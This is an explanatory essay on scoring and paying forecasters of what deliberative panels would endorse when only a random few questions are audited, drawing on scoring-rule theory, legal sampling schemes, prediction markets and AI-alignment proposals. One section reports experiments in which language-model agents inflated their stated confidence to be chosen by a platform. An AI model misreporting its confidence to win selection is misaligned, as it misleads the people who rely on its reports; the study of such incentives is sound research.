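# Resolving Forecasts of Considered Values by Auditing a Random Few

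## Forecasting what people would endorse after deliberation

A value forecast is a stated probability that a given group of people would endorse a claim or policy after a specified deliberation. For example, a panel of a hundred adults might spend a weekend hearing evidence on a question and discussing it in small groups, then vote. A forecaster who thinks the panel would probably back a lower voting age might put the chance at 0.7. An opinion poll, by contrast, records what people think now. The forecast also differs from the forecaster's own view, since a person can oppose a lower voting age and still expect the panel to favour it.

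Political scientists call a panel of ordinary people picked by lot a mini-public. The idea is that people judge better once they have balanced information and have listened to others who disagree. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites democratic theorists from the late 1980s onward for that idea, and adds that panels can't be held often because a good process takes time and resources. A forecast of the panel's verdict can stand in for the panel and takes less of both.

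### Why anyone wants thousands of them

The demand for such forecasts in bulk comes largely from AI. Leike's *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) starts with value questions that chatbots face every day, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, expected harder questions to follow, such as which scientific research to pursue. He observed that technology companies mostly settle these questions on their own. He argued that a democratic process could write the general principles for a model but could not judge every data point used to train the model on them. Training requires millions of such judgements, and one reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral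 Codex Ten, points out that an AI might have reason to consult an assembly several times in a single chat session.

Leike proposed simulating the mini-public. Developers would collect value questions, hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the whole exchange. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views. The developers would then fine-tune a language model on the recordings, with these self-descriptions as context, to imitate how a person of a given background argues and decides. On a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds would debate, and a vote or some other rule would turn the debate into an answer. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT response that users who objected to it could press to start a simulated panel on whether the response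 was appropriate. They could read the debate or join in.

He suggested rerunning the simulation with different participants to see how much the answer depends on who takes part. He did not describe the output as a probability, but the share of runs that end in endorsement can be used as one. If 70 out of 100 do, a natural forecast is 0.7.

Leike also asked how developers would evaluate the simulation. He thought the usual training loss did not help much because it mostly reflects the choice of individual phrases. Participants could rate how well the model represents their views. He thought agreement with a real mini-public's decision on the same question came closest to measuring what matters, but it is also the most expensive measure because it requires holding a real mini-public. He wanted developers to keep checking some results with real people after the system was in use, in case the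 model performed badly on unfamiliar questions, and he wanted people to keep making the important decisions themselves.

Later experiments suggest that he was right to want the checks. In 2017 a South Korean panel deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents and put them through a similar process with each of six language models: an opening survey, short summaries of both sides' arguments, and three rounds of discussion in groups of six. Among the real panellists who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59.2% at the end. All six simulations got the verdict wrong, ending with a majority for halting construction. A forecaster who copied the panel's opening survey would have missed its final share by about two points, while the closest simulation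 missed it by ten.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five somewhat older models with 526 American voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative event. On questions about the opposing party, the voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated voters running on GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those running on three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and those running on DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because the real voters met for structured deliberation while the models in the main test only read briefings.

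Neither experiment quite tests Leike's scheme, because both used general-purpose models with a short profile of each participant, while he had in mind models fine-tuned on recorded deliberations. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning models to stand in for particular people in a consensus-finding exercise, and reports that the approach is feasible. A person or a model can also forecast without simulating anything, by looking at the arguments and current polls and stating a number. Whatever the method, only a real verdict can show whether the forecast was accurate.

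### Why the forecasts do not resolve

Most forecasts, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, resolve without anyone's help. A forecast of what a group would endorse after deliberation resolves only if somebody convenes the group and runs the deliberation, and for nearly every question nobody will pay for that. The group's verdict could still be obtained in principle, unlike what people would think after a thousand years of reflection.

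Real verdicts are therefore scarce. A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they deliberate. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has the largest collection of these polls, having run a little over 150, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares language models' influence on users with the effects of deliberation. One poll can cover dozens of proposals, so there are more verdicts than polls, but still far fewer than the millions of questions Leike had in mind.

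Old verdicts are also a poor test for a language model, because its training data may include them. When Jang and colleagues asked their six models directly what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended, all six answered correctly. Recalling a verdict is not forecasting it, so a fair test needs a deliberation that has not happened yet.

If a question never gets a verdict, forecasters have nothing to gain from accuracy, because a forecast of 0.7 that took a day of reading looks the same as one that took two seconds. An audit is meant to fix this by holding the deliberation on a question and scoring the forecasts against its verdict.

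### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which can serve as a payment. Let the verdict y be 1 if the group endorses the claim and 0 if it does not. Let p be the probability the forecaster assigns to endorsement, and r the probability she reports. The organiser sees r and eventually y, but never p. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if the forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if she can do so only by reporting p.

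Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the organiser pays 1 minus the distance between report and verdict, so that a report of 0.7 earns 0.7 if the group endorses and 0.3 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability of endorsement is 0.7 can expect to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting it honestly, but 0.70 by exaggerating and reporting 1.

Squaring the distance fixes the problem and gives the quadratic score, 1 − (r − y)². Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. They write it as a penalty, (r − y)², which the forecaster tries to minimize. Subtracting the penalty from 1 turns it into a reward without changing the best report. The payments for a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 are as follows.

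| Report | Score if endorsed | Score if not endorsed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The honest report earns 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Going up to 0.9 gains a little if the panel endorses the claim and loses a lot if it does not, and the expected score falls to 0.75. The same holds for any belief, because the expected score rearranges to

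1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the verdict is, and the forecaster's report does not affect it. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p.

The rule also rewards research. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a question and would say 0.5, for an expected score of 0.75. If a day's reading is equally likely to move her belief to 0.7 or 0.3, it raises her expected score by 0.04 to 0.79 either way, provided that a verdict arrives. All of this assumes that she wants the highest expected payment, does not mind risk, and has no stake in what the organiser will believe.

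### A thousand questions and twenty audits

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and money for 20 deliberations. Forecasters give a probability for every question. Once all the forecasts are in, the organisation draws 20 questions at random, convenes a panel to deliberate on each, and scores the forecasts for those questions against the panels' verdicts. The other 980 questions are never resolved. Every question has the same audit probability, q = 20/1,000 = 0.02, regardless of what anyone forecast.

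Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two uses of scoring rules: encouraging forecasters to be careful and honest, and measuring how good the forecasts are. Both uses also apply to audits.

A forecaster who does not know which 20 questions will be drawn has some reason to work carefully on all 1,000. If the organisation published the list in advance, it could still assess the forecasts on those 20, but nobody would have a reason to work on the other 980.

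Accuracy can be measured afterwards without any payment, as Jang and colleagues did with models that had no reward at stake. If the 20 audited questions are drawn at random, their average score is an unbiased but rough estimate of the average over all 1,000, including the 980 that no panel will consider. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7 on every question, and one forecaster reports 0.7 each time while a rival exaggerates and reports 0.9. If 14 of the 20 panels endorse, which is the expected number, the honest forecaster averages 0.79 and the rival 0.75. If 16 endorse, they tie. If 17 or more endorse, which has about an 11% chance when the verdicts are independent, the rival scores higher.

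Deterring careless forecasts and measuring average accuracy can require auditing different questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of forecasts are hard to compare, because some events are easier to predict than others. An organisation that audits only the forecasts it finds suspicious may deter careless forecasters very effectively, but the average score it gets covers only those suspicious forecasts.

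The auditing designs all treat the panel's verdict as the right answer and differ over how to pay people for predicting it. Leike conceded that a democratic process can reach a foolish result, and Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that the scheme would bind the future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from one particular year. These are objections to relying on the verdict, and they would apply just as much if a panel met on every question.

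There are three main positions on how to audit and pay forecasters. Some would draw the audits at random and multiply the payment on each audited forecast by 1/q, here 50, where q is the probability of an audit. This keeps the expected payment the same as if every question had its panel. Others would also draw at random but pay only the plain score on audited forecasts and nothing on the rest, since honesty is the most profitable policy either way. Still others think a uniform draw wastes expensive deliberations, and would choose which forecasts to audit, for instance those on which forecasters disagree or where a mistake would do most harm.

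Much of the disagreement between them is about the multiplier. Without it, the value of a day's reading falls from 0.04 to 0.0008, which may be too little to get anyone to read. But the multiplier makes a forecaster's income depend on a few very large payments, so luck can matter more than skill, and a forecaster who dislikes risk may shift her reports away from her true beliefs to make the payments safer. There is also disagreement about how much a trustworthy deliberation costs and how often a second panel would reach the same verdict as the first, which affects how many audits are worth buying. Every design depends on forecasters believing that the organiser has not rigged the choice of questions or pressured the panel.

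## The case for random audits with scaled-up payments

People who would multiply each audited payment by 1/q, where q is the probability of an audit, treat unresolved forecasts as a problem of cost. If an organiser can afford a panel for only one question in fifty, they can compensate by paying fifty times as much on that question. Versions of this argument appeared in proposals for betting markets and courts long before anyone wanted large numbers of forecasts about deliberation.

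### Hanson's audit lottery

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson proposed that scientists bet on the questions they argue about. He thought universities rewarded academics for being popular, and that a market would reward them for being right. Traders would buy and sell coupons that pay $10 if a particular claim proves true. If the coupons sell for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

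Somebody has to decide whether the claim was true, and careful judges are expensive. In Hanson's example, John and Mary have put $10 into a market on whether it will rain on Monday. The market may spend up to 10% of its money, or $1, on judging, but the meteorologist who would judge the question charges $5. Hanson's solution was an "audit lottery", in which the market gambles its whole $10 with an outsider for a chance of ending up with $50. If it wins, 10% of the money is enough to pay the meteorologist. If it loses, the bettors' coupons become worthless and nobody needs a judge.

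At fair odds the market wins the gamble one time in five. The correct coupon then pays $45 after the fee, so before the gamble it is worth $9 on average. John and Mary therefore have the same average reward for being right as if a judge had agreed to work for $1, and the expected spending on judges is the $1 they could afford. In the notation used for audits, q is 1/5 and the multiplier is 5.

Hanson thought that audit lotteries could pay for very thorough judging, even by jurors from widely different cultures who would train in a specialty before hearing the case. He saw risk aversion as the main limit, since most people do not want to stake much on a tiny chance of a fortune. He expected moral questions to be harder to settle than scientific ones, because opinions on them may never converge. A value forecast avoids part of that difficulty because it concerns the verdict of one specified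 panel, which the panel can reach even if others would never agree with it.

### Lotteries in law

Hanson cited Mitchell Polinsky's 1983 textbook, *An Introduction to Law and Economics*, for the audit lottery. Economists who study law had long argued that an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (Abramowicz, 2025) cites a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker in which the fine depends on the chance of catching the offender. Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied similar reasoning to civil damages in 1998. If courts hold a company liable for only one in four of the injuries it causes, the company should pay four times the damage whenever it is held liable.

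Nobody knows exactly how many offenders escape, so the right multiplier is a guess. But a court or an organiser that draws lots sets the probability itself, so it knows the right multiplier. Abramowicz, a law professor, credits James Miller with first proposing, in January 1997, that lawsuits be chosen for trial at random. Miller suggested that the two sides could agree to go to trial with a small probability t and multiply the verdict by 1/t.

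Later that year, Hanson's *Double or Nothing Lawsuits* applied the idea to harms too small to be worth a trial. If a neighbour's noisy party does you $50 of damage, suing costs far more than you could win. Hanson would let you gamble the claim, double or nothing, as often as you like. After ten rounds you would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding a claim worth $51,200, which is enough to take to court. Knowing this, your neighbour would have a reason to offer you about $50 at the start, or to hold a quieter party. Most value questions, like the $50 claim, are too small to justify a panel of their own.

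*A Simple Proposal to Halve Litigation Costs* (Rosenberg and Shavell 2005) proposes that courts routinely drop half of all cases at random and double the damages in the rest, leaving the average payment about the same. Abramowicz finds it surprising that Rosenberg and Shavell stopped at one half, since both had elsewhere supported multipliers equal to one over the probability, whatever that probability was. They worried that larger multipliers would expose plaintiffs and defendants to too much risk. They also conceded that the savings would fall short of half, because the parties would spend more on each trial that went ahead. Scaled payments also tempt forecasters to spend more, because they have fifty times as much to gain from influencing a panel once the organiser has drawn their question.

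Under the scheme, half of the people with good claims would get nothing. This objection is weaker against random audits, because the organiser does not owe forecasters compensation for an injury, and forecasters can decide in advance whether a 2% chance of a large payment is worth their time.

In 2007, Robert Jackson and David Rosenberg proposed a version for pollution inspections that is close to the running example. A regulator would inspect one randomly chosen source at each company and multiply any fine by the number of sources the company owns. A company with 50 sources would face the same expected fine as if the regulator had inspected them all, as long as it did not know in advance which one the regulator would choose. The sources need not resemble one another. Rosenberg similarly argues in *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability* that random sampling can handle legal claims that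 have nothing in common except the defendant. Likewise, an organiser can put a question about the voting age and one about racist jokes into the same draw.

### Pricing what a tribunal would say

In *Random Selection for Scaling Standards*, Abramowicz (2021) describes a scheme even closer to value forecasting. He imagines a government that wants to compensate everyone whom a climate law hurts disproportionately. Officials could not hear millions of cases individually, and detailed rules would miss people such as waiters at a diner where coal miners eat. So claimants would sell their claims to private firms. The government would then draw perhaps 1,000 claims at random, have a tribunal examine each carefully, and divide the entire fund among the firms holding those sampled claims, in proportion to the tribunal's valuations.

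A firm would pay more for a claim that it expected the tribunal to value highly, and competition would push prices up towards the expected payout. Firms would in effect be forecasting the tribunal's considered judgement in millions of cases, though the tribunal would hear very few of them. Abramowicz argues that this could work even for a very vague standard, and gives the deliberately silly example of a "Goodness and Niceness Commission" that rewards good and nice acts. Firms would consider whatever they expected the judges to care about, including things that nobody would have thought to put into a rule.

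The firms have already priced every claim, so Abramowicz's tribunal does not need to extrapolate from the cases it hears to the rest. Friedman, in *More Justice for Less Money*, describes a court that did this in the asbestos litigation Cimino v. Raymark. It tried 160 of 2,298 cases and gave all the plaintiffs in each group the average verdict from that group's trials. An organiser who audits forecasts is in the same position as Abramowicz's tribunal. The forecasts supply the answers to the 980 unaudited questions, and the 20 audits are there to make the forecasters take care over them.

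Abramowicz prefers a fixed fund because it lets the legislature, rather than the judges, decide how much to spend. But a fixed fund distorts prices when the sample is small. He simulated 1,000 claims with evenly spread values. When the tribunal heard only two claims, the smallest claim earned on average more than six times its value, and the largest earned about 70% of its value. When the tribunal heard 100, both earned within about 1% of their value.

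A fixed prize can distort forecasts too. Suppose two forecasters split a prize for one audited question in proportion to their quadratic scores. One reports 0.5, which scores 0.75 whatever the panel decides. The other believes the chance of endorsement is 0.7, but she maximizes her expected share by reporting about 0.62. An extra point of score adds more to her share when her score is low, so she accepts a smaller share if the panel endorses in exchange for a larger one if it does not.

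Abramowicz also describes an alternative in which the government pays each selected claim its full valuation divided by its probability of selection. A $100,000 claim with a one in a thousand chance of selection would pay $100 million if selected. This makes the total cost unpredictable, but no claim's payment depends on which others the government selects. This is inverse-probability scaling, and if a proper score replaces the valuation, forecasters maximize their expected payment by forecasting honestly.

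### Why the scaled payment is proper

Let z be 1 if the organiser audits a question and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's payment is

(z/q) × S(r, y),

where S(r, y) is the score for report r and verdict y. She receives nothing if there is no audit, and her score divided by q if there is one.

The organiser audits with probability q, and the forecaster thinks the panel would endorse with probability p. If the draw has nothing to do with the verdict, the chance of an audit that ends in endorsement is q × p, and the chance of an audit that ends in rejection is q × (1 − p). Her expected payment is therefore

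qp × S(r, 1)/q + q(1 − p) × S(r, 0)/q.

The q's cancel, leaving

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

This is the score she would expect if every question had a panel. Under a strictly proper rule, it is highest only when r equals p, so the scaled payment is also strictly proper. The proof works for any strictly proper score and any audit probability above zero.

In the running example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it has a 1.4% chance of receiving 45.50, a 0.6% chance of receiving 25.50 and a 98% chance of receiving nothing. The average payment is 0.79, the same as in the fully audited case.

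The organiser draws exactly 20 of the 1,000 questions, so drawing one makes each of the others slightly less likely to be drawn. The proof holds despite this dependence, because it considers one question at a time and the expected payments add up. In total, the forecaster receives 1,000 times her average score on the 20 audited questions.

Her incentive to report honestly does not depend on the multiplier. If the organiser pays the plain score on audited questions and nothing on the rest, her expected payment is q times her expected score. Multiplying all the expected scores by the same positive number does not change which report has the highest one, as the figures for a belief of 0.7 show.

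| Report | Scaled payment if audited and endorsed | Scaled payment if audited and rejected | Expected payment, scaled | Expected payment, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.50 | 37.50 | 0.75 | 0.0150 |
| 0.7 | 45.50 | 25.50 | 0.79 | 0.0158 |
| 0.9 | 49.50 | 9.50 | 0.75 | 0.0150 |
| 1.0 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.0140 |

### What the multiplier is for

Scaling up the payments keeps effort worthwhile for forecasters. A forecaster who wants at least 0.01 for a day's reading will do it for the 0.04 it earns her with scaling, but not for the 0.0008 it earns her without.

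When q is the same for every question, though, paying $1 a point and multiplying by 50 is the same as paying $50 a point without scaling. Scaling matters more when audit probabilities differ between questions. Suppose some panels need expensive experts, so the organiser audits those questions with probability 0.002 instead of 0.02. Without scaling, forecasters who know this have a tenth as much reason to work on the expert questions as on the others. Dividing each payment by its question's q makes the expected payment per point the same for every question.

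Scaling also matters when the report affects something else the forecaster receives. Suppose the organiser pays a bonus of 0.005 for every forecast of at least 0.8, perhaps because confident forecasts are easier to act on. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster whose report differs from her belief by d loses d² in expected score. If the organiser multiplies the score by fifty to offset paying it only one time in fifty, she gains by raising her report to 0.8 only if her belief is already above about 0.73, since a bigger shift loses more than the bonus. Without scaling, the expected loss is only 0.02 × d², so she gains by raising her report to 0.8 whenever her belief is above 0.3.

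The multiplier can also correct for an organiser who audits some reports more often than others. Without it, forecasters would shift their reports towards those more likely to be audited and paid. Dividing each payment by the probability of auditing that report removes this incentive.

### When confidence decides who is chosen

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, combine random audits with a payment rule for forecasters who compete to be chosen. Several AI agents each produce an answer and state how likely it is to be right, and a platform selects the most confident few. For value forecasts, several AI systems could each draft a policy and predict whether a panel would endorse it, with only the most promising draft going to decision-makers.

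A proper score alone cannot keep such agents honest. An agent just below the cut-off can get over it with a tiny exaggeration, which barely lowers its expected score but gains it the whole benefit of being chosen. If that benefit is b and the score has weight η (eta), exaggerating by d leaves the agent better off whenever b is greater than η × d². However large the organiser makes η, some agents will be close enough to the cut-off to gain by exaggerating.

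Their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism pays each agent

−G − C + (z/q) × [x × y + η × S(r, y)].

G is the benefit the agent gets from being chosen, which the platform takes back. C is a "pivot charge" equal to the value that the other agents lose, according to their own reports, because this agent took part. The part in square brackets, which is paid only after an audit, contains the value of the agent's position, x, if its answer proves right, plus the agent's proper score. An agent that is not chosen has an x of zero but can still be audited and earn the score.

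Suppose two systems compete for one place worth 1, and η is also 1. System A believes that a panel would endorse its draft with probability 0.7, and system B reports 0.8 for its own. Being chosen is worth 0.05 to A. Under the score alone, A can gain that 0.05 by reporting 0.81, which lowers its expected score by 0.0121. Under the full mechanism, the platform takes back the 0.05 and charges A 0.8 for displacing B. A expects to receive only 0.7 from the audited part, so it loses another 0.1 in addition to the 0.0121.

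The example also shows why this mechanism needs scaling. A is certain to pay the charge of 0.8, but the matching payment depends on an audit. With q at 0.02 and no multiplier, A could expect only 0.014 back for taking the place. Agents would then have reason to understate their confidence to avoid being chosen.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the honest report is an agent's single best choice, whatever it believes and whatever the others report. Once the benefit and its deduction cancel, an agent's expected payoff has three parts. The first is the total value of the selection, counting the agent's own answer at its true belief and everyone else's at their reports. The platform chooses the selection with the highest reported value, so an honest report leads it to maximise this total. The second is the value the others could have reached without the agent, which its report cannot affect. The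 third is the proper score, which is highest only at the honest report. With the quadratic score, a report that is off by d lowers the agent's expected payoff by at least η × d².

The theorem assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round and cannot change their answers after seeing the rules. It also requires the platform to know exactly how much being chosen is worth to them, set the audit probability before the reports come in, and audit answers it did not choose as well as those it did. An organiser that convened panels only on policies it planned to adopt would break that last condition.

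The proof also leaves out benefits that the platform does not control. A forecaster who wants a lower voting age gains if decision-makers read a forecast of 0.9, and the organiser cannot reliably price that gain and deduct it. The proof does not cover collusion between agents either.

### How language models responded

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in this way. They gave each of 200 web-search queries to six agents, running on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a platform chose two agents per query. Each agent found its documents and stated its confidence. The researchers then kept the documents and the first confidence statements fixed, and asked the agents to state their confidence again under different payoff rules.

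When agents were rewarded only for being chosen, their average reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request to restate it. Of the agents that had been below the cut-off, 95.8% now reported enough confidence to cross it. Adding a proper score cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. As the theory predicts, the score discouraged large exaggerations much more than small ones that were just enough to be chosen.

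In another test, the agents could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one. They also saw their competitors' reports, so they could work out how far they needed to exaggerate. With a proper score alone, 75.3% crossed the cut-off, more than without the tool, so understanding the rules better did not make the flawed rule safer.

Taking back the benefit of being chosen made the biggest difference. A simpler rule that did this and kept the proper score, but had no pivot charge, reduced crossings to 2.1%, compared with 0.8% for the full mechanism. Craig Boutilier proposed the simpler rule in 2011, and it is also strictly truthful in theory when the platform knows the benefit exactly. In this test, it produced the same selection as honest reports on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% for the full mechanism.

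The full mechanism's advantage over the simpler rule is that it is less sensitive to errors in estimating the benefit of being chosen. In simulations where the platform knew the benefit exactly, both produced the honest selection 100% of the time. When the platform's estimate was off by 5%, the full mechanism still did so 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule. An organiser that knows only roughly what being chosen is worth should therefore expect some exaggeration under either rule.

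These experiments are good evidence that language models inflate their confidence when it affects who is chosen, and that removing the reward for being chosen helps. They are weaker evidence about rare audits. The default audit probability was 0.3, fifteen times the 0.02 of the running example, and the tool gave agents payoffs already averaged over the draw. The agents did not have to stay careful through a long run of questions that nobody checked. Payments also vary much more as audits become rarer, and the averaged payoffs don't show this variation.

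### When some verdicts go missing

The basic proof assumes that the draw does not depend on the report or the verdict, that every question drawn gets a verdict, and that forecasters care only about their average payment. The second assumption is easy to break by accident, because a panel may not finish even when the draw is fair.

Suppose that panels which would endorse a policy always finish, while panels which would reject it finish only half the time. Perhaps the arguments against the policy are complicated and the panel runs out of time. The organiser drops the unfinished panels and pays on the rest, multiplying by 50 as usual. A forecaster's expected payment is now

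p × S(r, 1) + ½ × (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

A rejection counts for half as much as it should, so she can afford to worry less about it. Her best report becomes

r = p / (p + ½ × (1 − p)),

which for a belief of 0.7 is 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82. Reporting 0.82 earns her 0.726 on average, and the honest 0.70 earns 0.714.

The 20 audits show the same effect. If the chance of endorsement is 0.7 on every question, the organiser can expect 14 panels to endorse and 6 to reject if all 20 finished. Three of the 6 never finish, so 14 of the 17 verdicts, or 82%, are endorsements. An organiser that checked the forecasts against these verdicts would conclude that the honest forecaster had been too cautious and that the one who reported 0.82 had been right.

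The multiplier cannot correct this, because the organiser divides by 0.02 when the true chance of seeing a rejection is 0.01. If the organiser knew that rejecting panels finish half the time, it could double the payment whenever a panel rejects, but it would first have to learn the completion rate. A simpler fix is to require every panel to vote by a deadline, finished or not, and to tell forecasters beforehand that this vote settles the question. The organiser could also announce that an unfinished panel counts as a failure to endorse. The chance of endorsement would then still be 0.7, so a forecaster's best report would also be 0.7.

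Replacing an unfinished panel with a new one helps only if panels on the same question would agree. If every panel would reject the policy, the organiser will eventually find one that finishes and rejects it. But if each new panel has its own 70% chance of endorsing the policy, the replacements that would reject it are again less likely to finish, and the first panel to finish endorses it 82% of the time.

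## The case for paying only on audited forecasts, without scaling

When every question has the same chance of an audit, honest forecasts earn the highest expected payment with or without the multiplier, so some people would leave it out. They would base the size of the payments on what they can afford and what the forecasters' work costs, rather than on how rare the audits are.

The main advantage of unscaled payments is a small, predictable bill. At $1 a point, a forecaster can't earn more than $20 from 20 audits, however many questions she answered. With scaling, a single audited forecast can cost up to $50 when the organiser audits one question in 50, and up to $10,000 when it audits one in 10,000. Unscaled payments are also easier to explain, and the organiser doesn't have to know the audit probability in advance. If money runs short and the organiser convenes 15 panels instead of 20,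 forecasters earn less on average, but the same reports still maximise their expected pay.

The drawback is that small payments on rare audits may not be worth working for.

### When thinking pays

Suppose the organiser pays B dollars per point of score. Thinking harder about a question raises the forecaster's expected score by g and costs her c dollars' worth of effort. If she cares only about money, she will do it only when

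q × B × g > c.

In the running example, a day's reading that moves her belief from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3 has a g of 0.04. If the day costs her $200 and q is 0.02, then B must exceed $250,000. Nobody would pay that for an ordinary value question. Scaling would not lower this amount, since $5,000 a point multiplied by 50 is also $250,000.

Rare audits become affordable when thinking about a question costs little. If a language model can gain the same 0.04 points for five cents of computing, a rate of $62.50 a point covers its costs, and the organiser pays at most $1,250 for 20 audits.

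Unscaled payments become affordable when one piece of work improves many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster spends a day, at a cost of $200, learning how panels usually vote, and this raises her expected score by 0.04 on each of 1,000 questions. If 20 are audited, her expected total score on those rises by 0.8 points, so paying $250 a point covers her cost.

Plain payments therefore suit language models and people who build general methods. They give forecasters little reason to study what is specific to one question, so a method that does well on average can still miss the local fact that would decide a particular panel's vote.

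An organiser could avoid the problem by hiring forecasters at a fixed wage and paying more when their reasoning looks careful. Checking reasoning is usually much cheaper than convening a panel. But this rewards forecasters for convincing the organiser, and an organiser with a mistaken idea of how panels vote would reward forecasters who shared that mistake.

### Distilled human judgement

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed auditing far fewer than one question in fifty. His *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018) responded to the scammers who had overrun cryptocurrency discussions on Twitter. Anyone could make an even-money bet on whether a moderator, whom he called Doug, would approve a post, by upvoting it to bet that he would or downvoting it to bet that he would not. If people bet 40 coins on approval and 30 against, each upvoter would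 risk only three-quarters of their stake, so that both sides had the same amount at risk.

Apps could hide any post with more downvotes than upvotes, without waiting for Doug to judge it. A day or two later, he would judge fewer than 0.01% of posts. The system could pick these uniformly at random, or give each post a chance proportional to the money bet on it. Bettors on all other posts would get their money back. Buterin had earlier credited many of the ideas behind such markets to another Ethereum researcher, Vlad Zamfir, in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015).

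At this stage, Buterin wanted to use the scheme only against obvious spam and scams. On more subjective matters, he thought votes should record what a community thinks, not what it expects a moderator to think. *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024) extends the scheme to any process for reaching judgements that a community trusts but finds slow and expensive. For each decision, the community opens a lightly subsidised market on what the process would decide, an idea Buterin credits to Hanson. It runs the process perhaps 0.01% of the time, and then pays traders according to the result. Traders who predict the process well make money and the others lose it, so over time the market should come to imitate the process. Buterin calls the market a "distilled" version of the process, borrowing the term for training a small AI model to imitate a large one.

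He expects AI to make such markets practical. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Info Finance* (2024), he argues that skilled traders won't analyse a question in detail for a few hundred dollars of profit, but that AI traders might produce fairly good information even in a market with $10 at stake.

The effort condition suggests that a $10 market is poorly suited to a 0.01% audit rate. A trader who can win at most $10, and only if there is an audit, has expected winnings of at most a tenth of a cent. That might pay for a quick check of a post with a cheap model, which may be enough to spot spam. It would not pay for research into how a panel would judge a difficult question, unless the same research helped with thousands of others.

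Readers of the 2018 post raised a similar worry. If a post is obviously spam, nobody will bet on its approval, so the people who bet against it win nothing even if Doug looks. One reader asked why anyone would build the tools to take part when payouts were so rare. Buterin replied that scammers would bet on their own posts to keep them visible for longer, and their losses would pay everyone else. If that was not enough, a forum could require each poster to bet a small amount, such as $0.50, on their own post. A reader who was trying the scheme on an Ethereum subreddit still expected most bets against spam to go unopposed and incur a transaction fee anyway.

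### What to do about questions without an audit

Buterin's 2024 essay lists three ways to treat the questions that never reach the expensive process. The community can reverse the trades and refund everyone, pay everyone zero, or resolve the question to 0 or 1, whichever was closer to the average price. These options give traders very different incentives, although the essay presents them as interchangeable.

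Suppose a coupon pays $1 if a panel endorses a policy, and trades are refunded unless the policy is audited, which has a 0.02 chance of happening. A trader who pays $0.60 for the coupon and believes the chance of endorsement is 0.7 expects to gain 0.02 × $0.10, or a fifth of a cent. She can expect a gain only if the coupon is underpriced, so the price should still settle near the chance of endorsement, provided people are willing to trade for such small gains.

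If unaudited coupons pay zero, a coupon pays only when the panel meets and then endorses the policy. The same trader values it at 0.02 × 0.7 dollars, or 1.4 cents, and anyone reading the price has to divide it by 0.02 to get back to 0.7. If an audit were certain, she would pay 70 cents for the coupon. At 1.4 cents, each dollar she stakes can pay out fifty times as much, so the lower price brings back the multiplier that scaling would have applied.

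Settling at the market price changes what traders are predicting. Suppose a trader thinks the panel would probably reject the policy, and puts the chance of endorsement at 0.3. She is also sure that the average price will end up above one half, perhaps because the policy is popular online. If there is no audit, the coupon will pay $1 regardless of what a panel would have said. Its value to her is

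0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.986.

She should buy at any price below that, even though she expects the panel to reject.

| Treatment of unaudited questions | Value of a coupon to this trader |
|---|---|
| Refund the stakes | 0.30 |
| Pay zero | 0.006 |
| Settle at the nearer of 0 and 1 | 0.986 |

A false price of this kind can sustain itself. Suppose every trader puts the chance of endorsement at 0.3 but expects the others to keep the price above one half. With an audit probability of q, a coupon is worth 1 − 0.7q to each of them, which is more than one half whenever q is below about 0.71. None of them can expect to gain by selling for less. To rule this out, the organiser would have to audit more than 71% of the questions, which would save little money.

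Settling at the market price pays traders on every question, which gives them an incentive to work even when audits are rare, but they would spend much of that work predicting what other traders will forecast.

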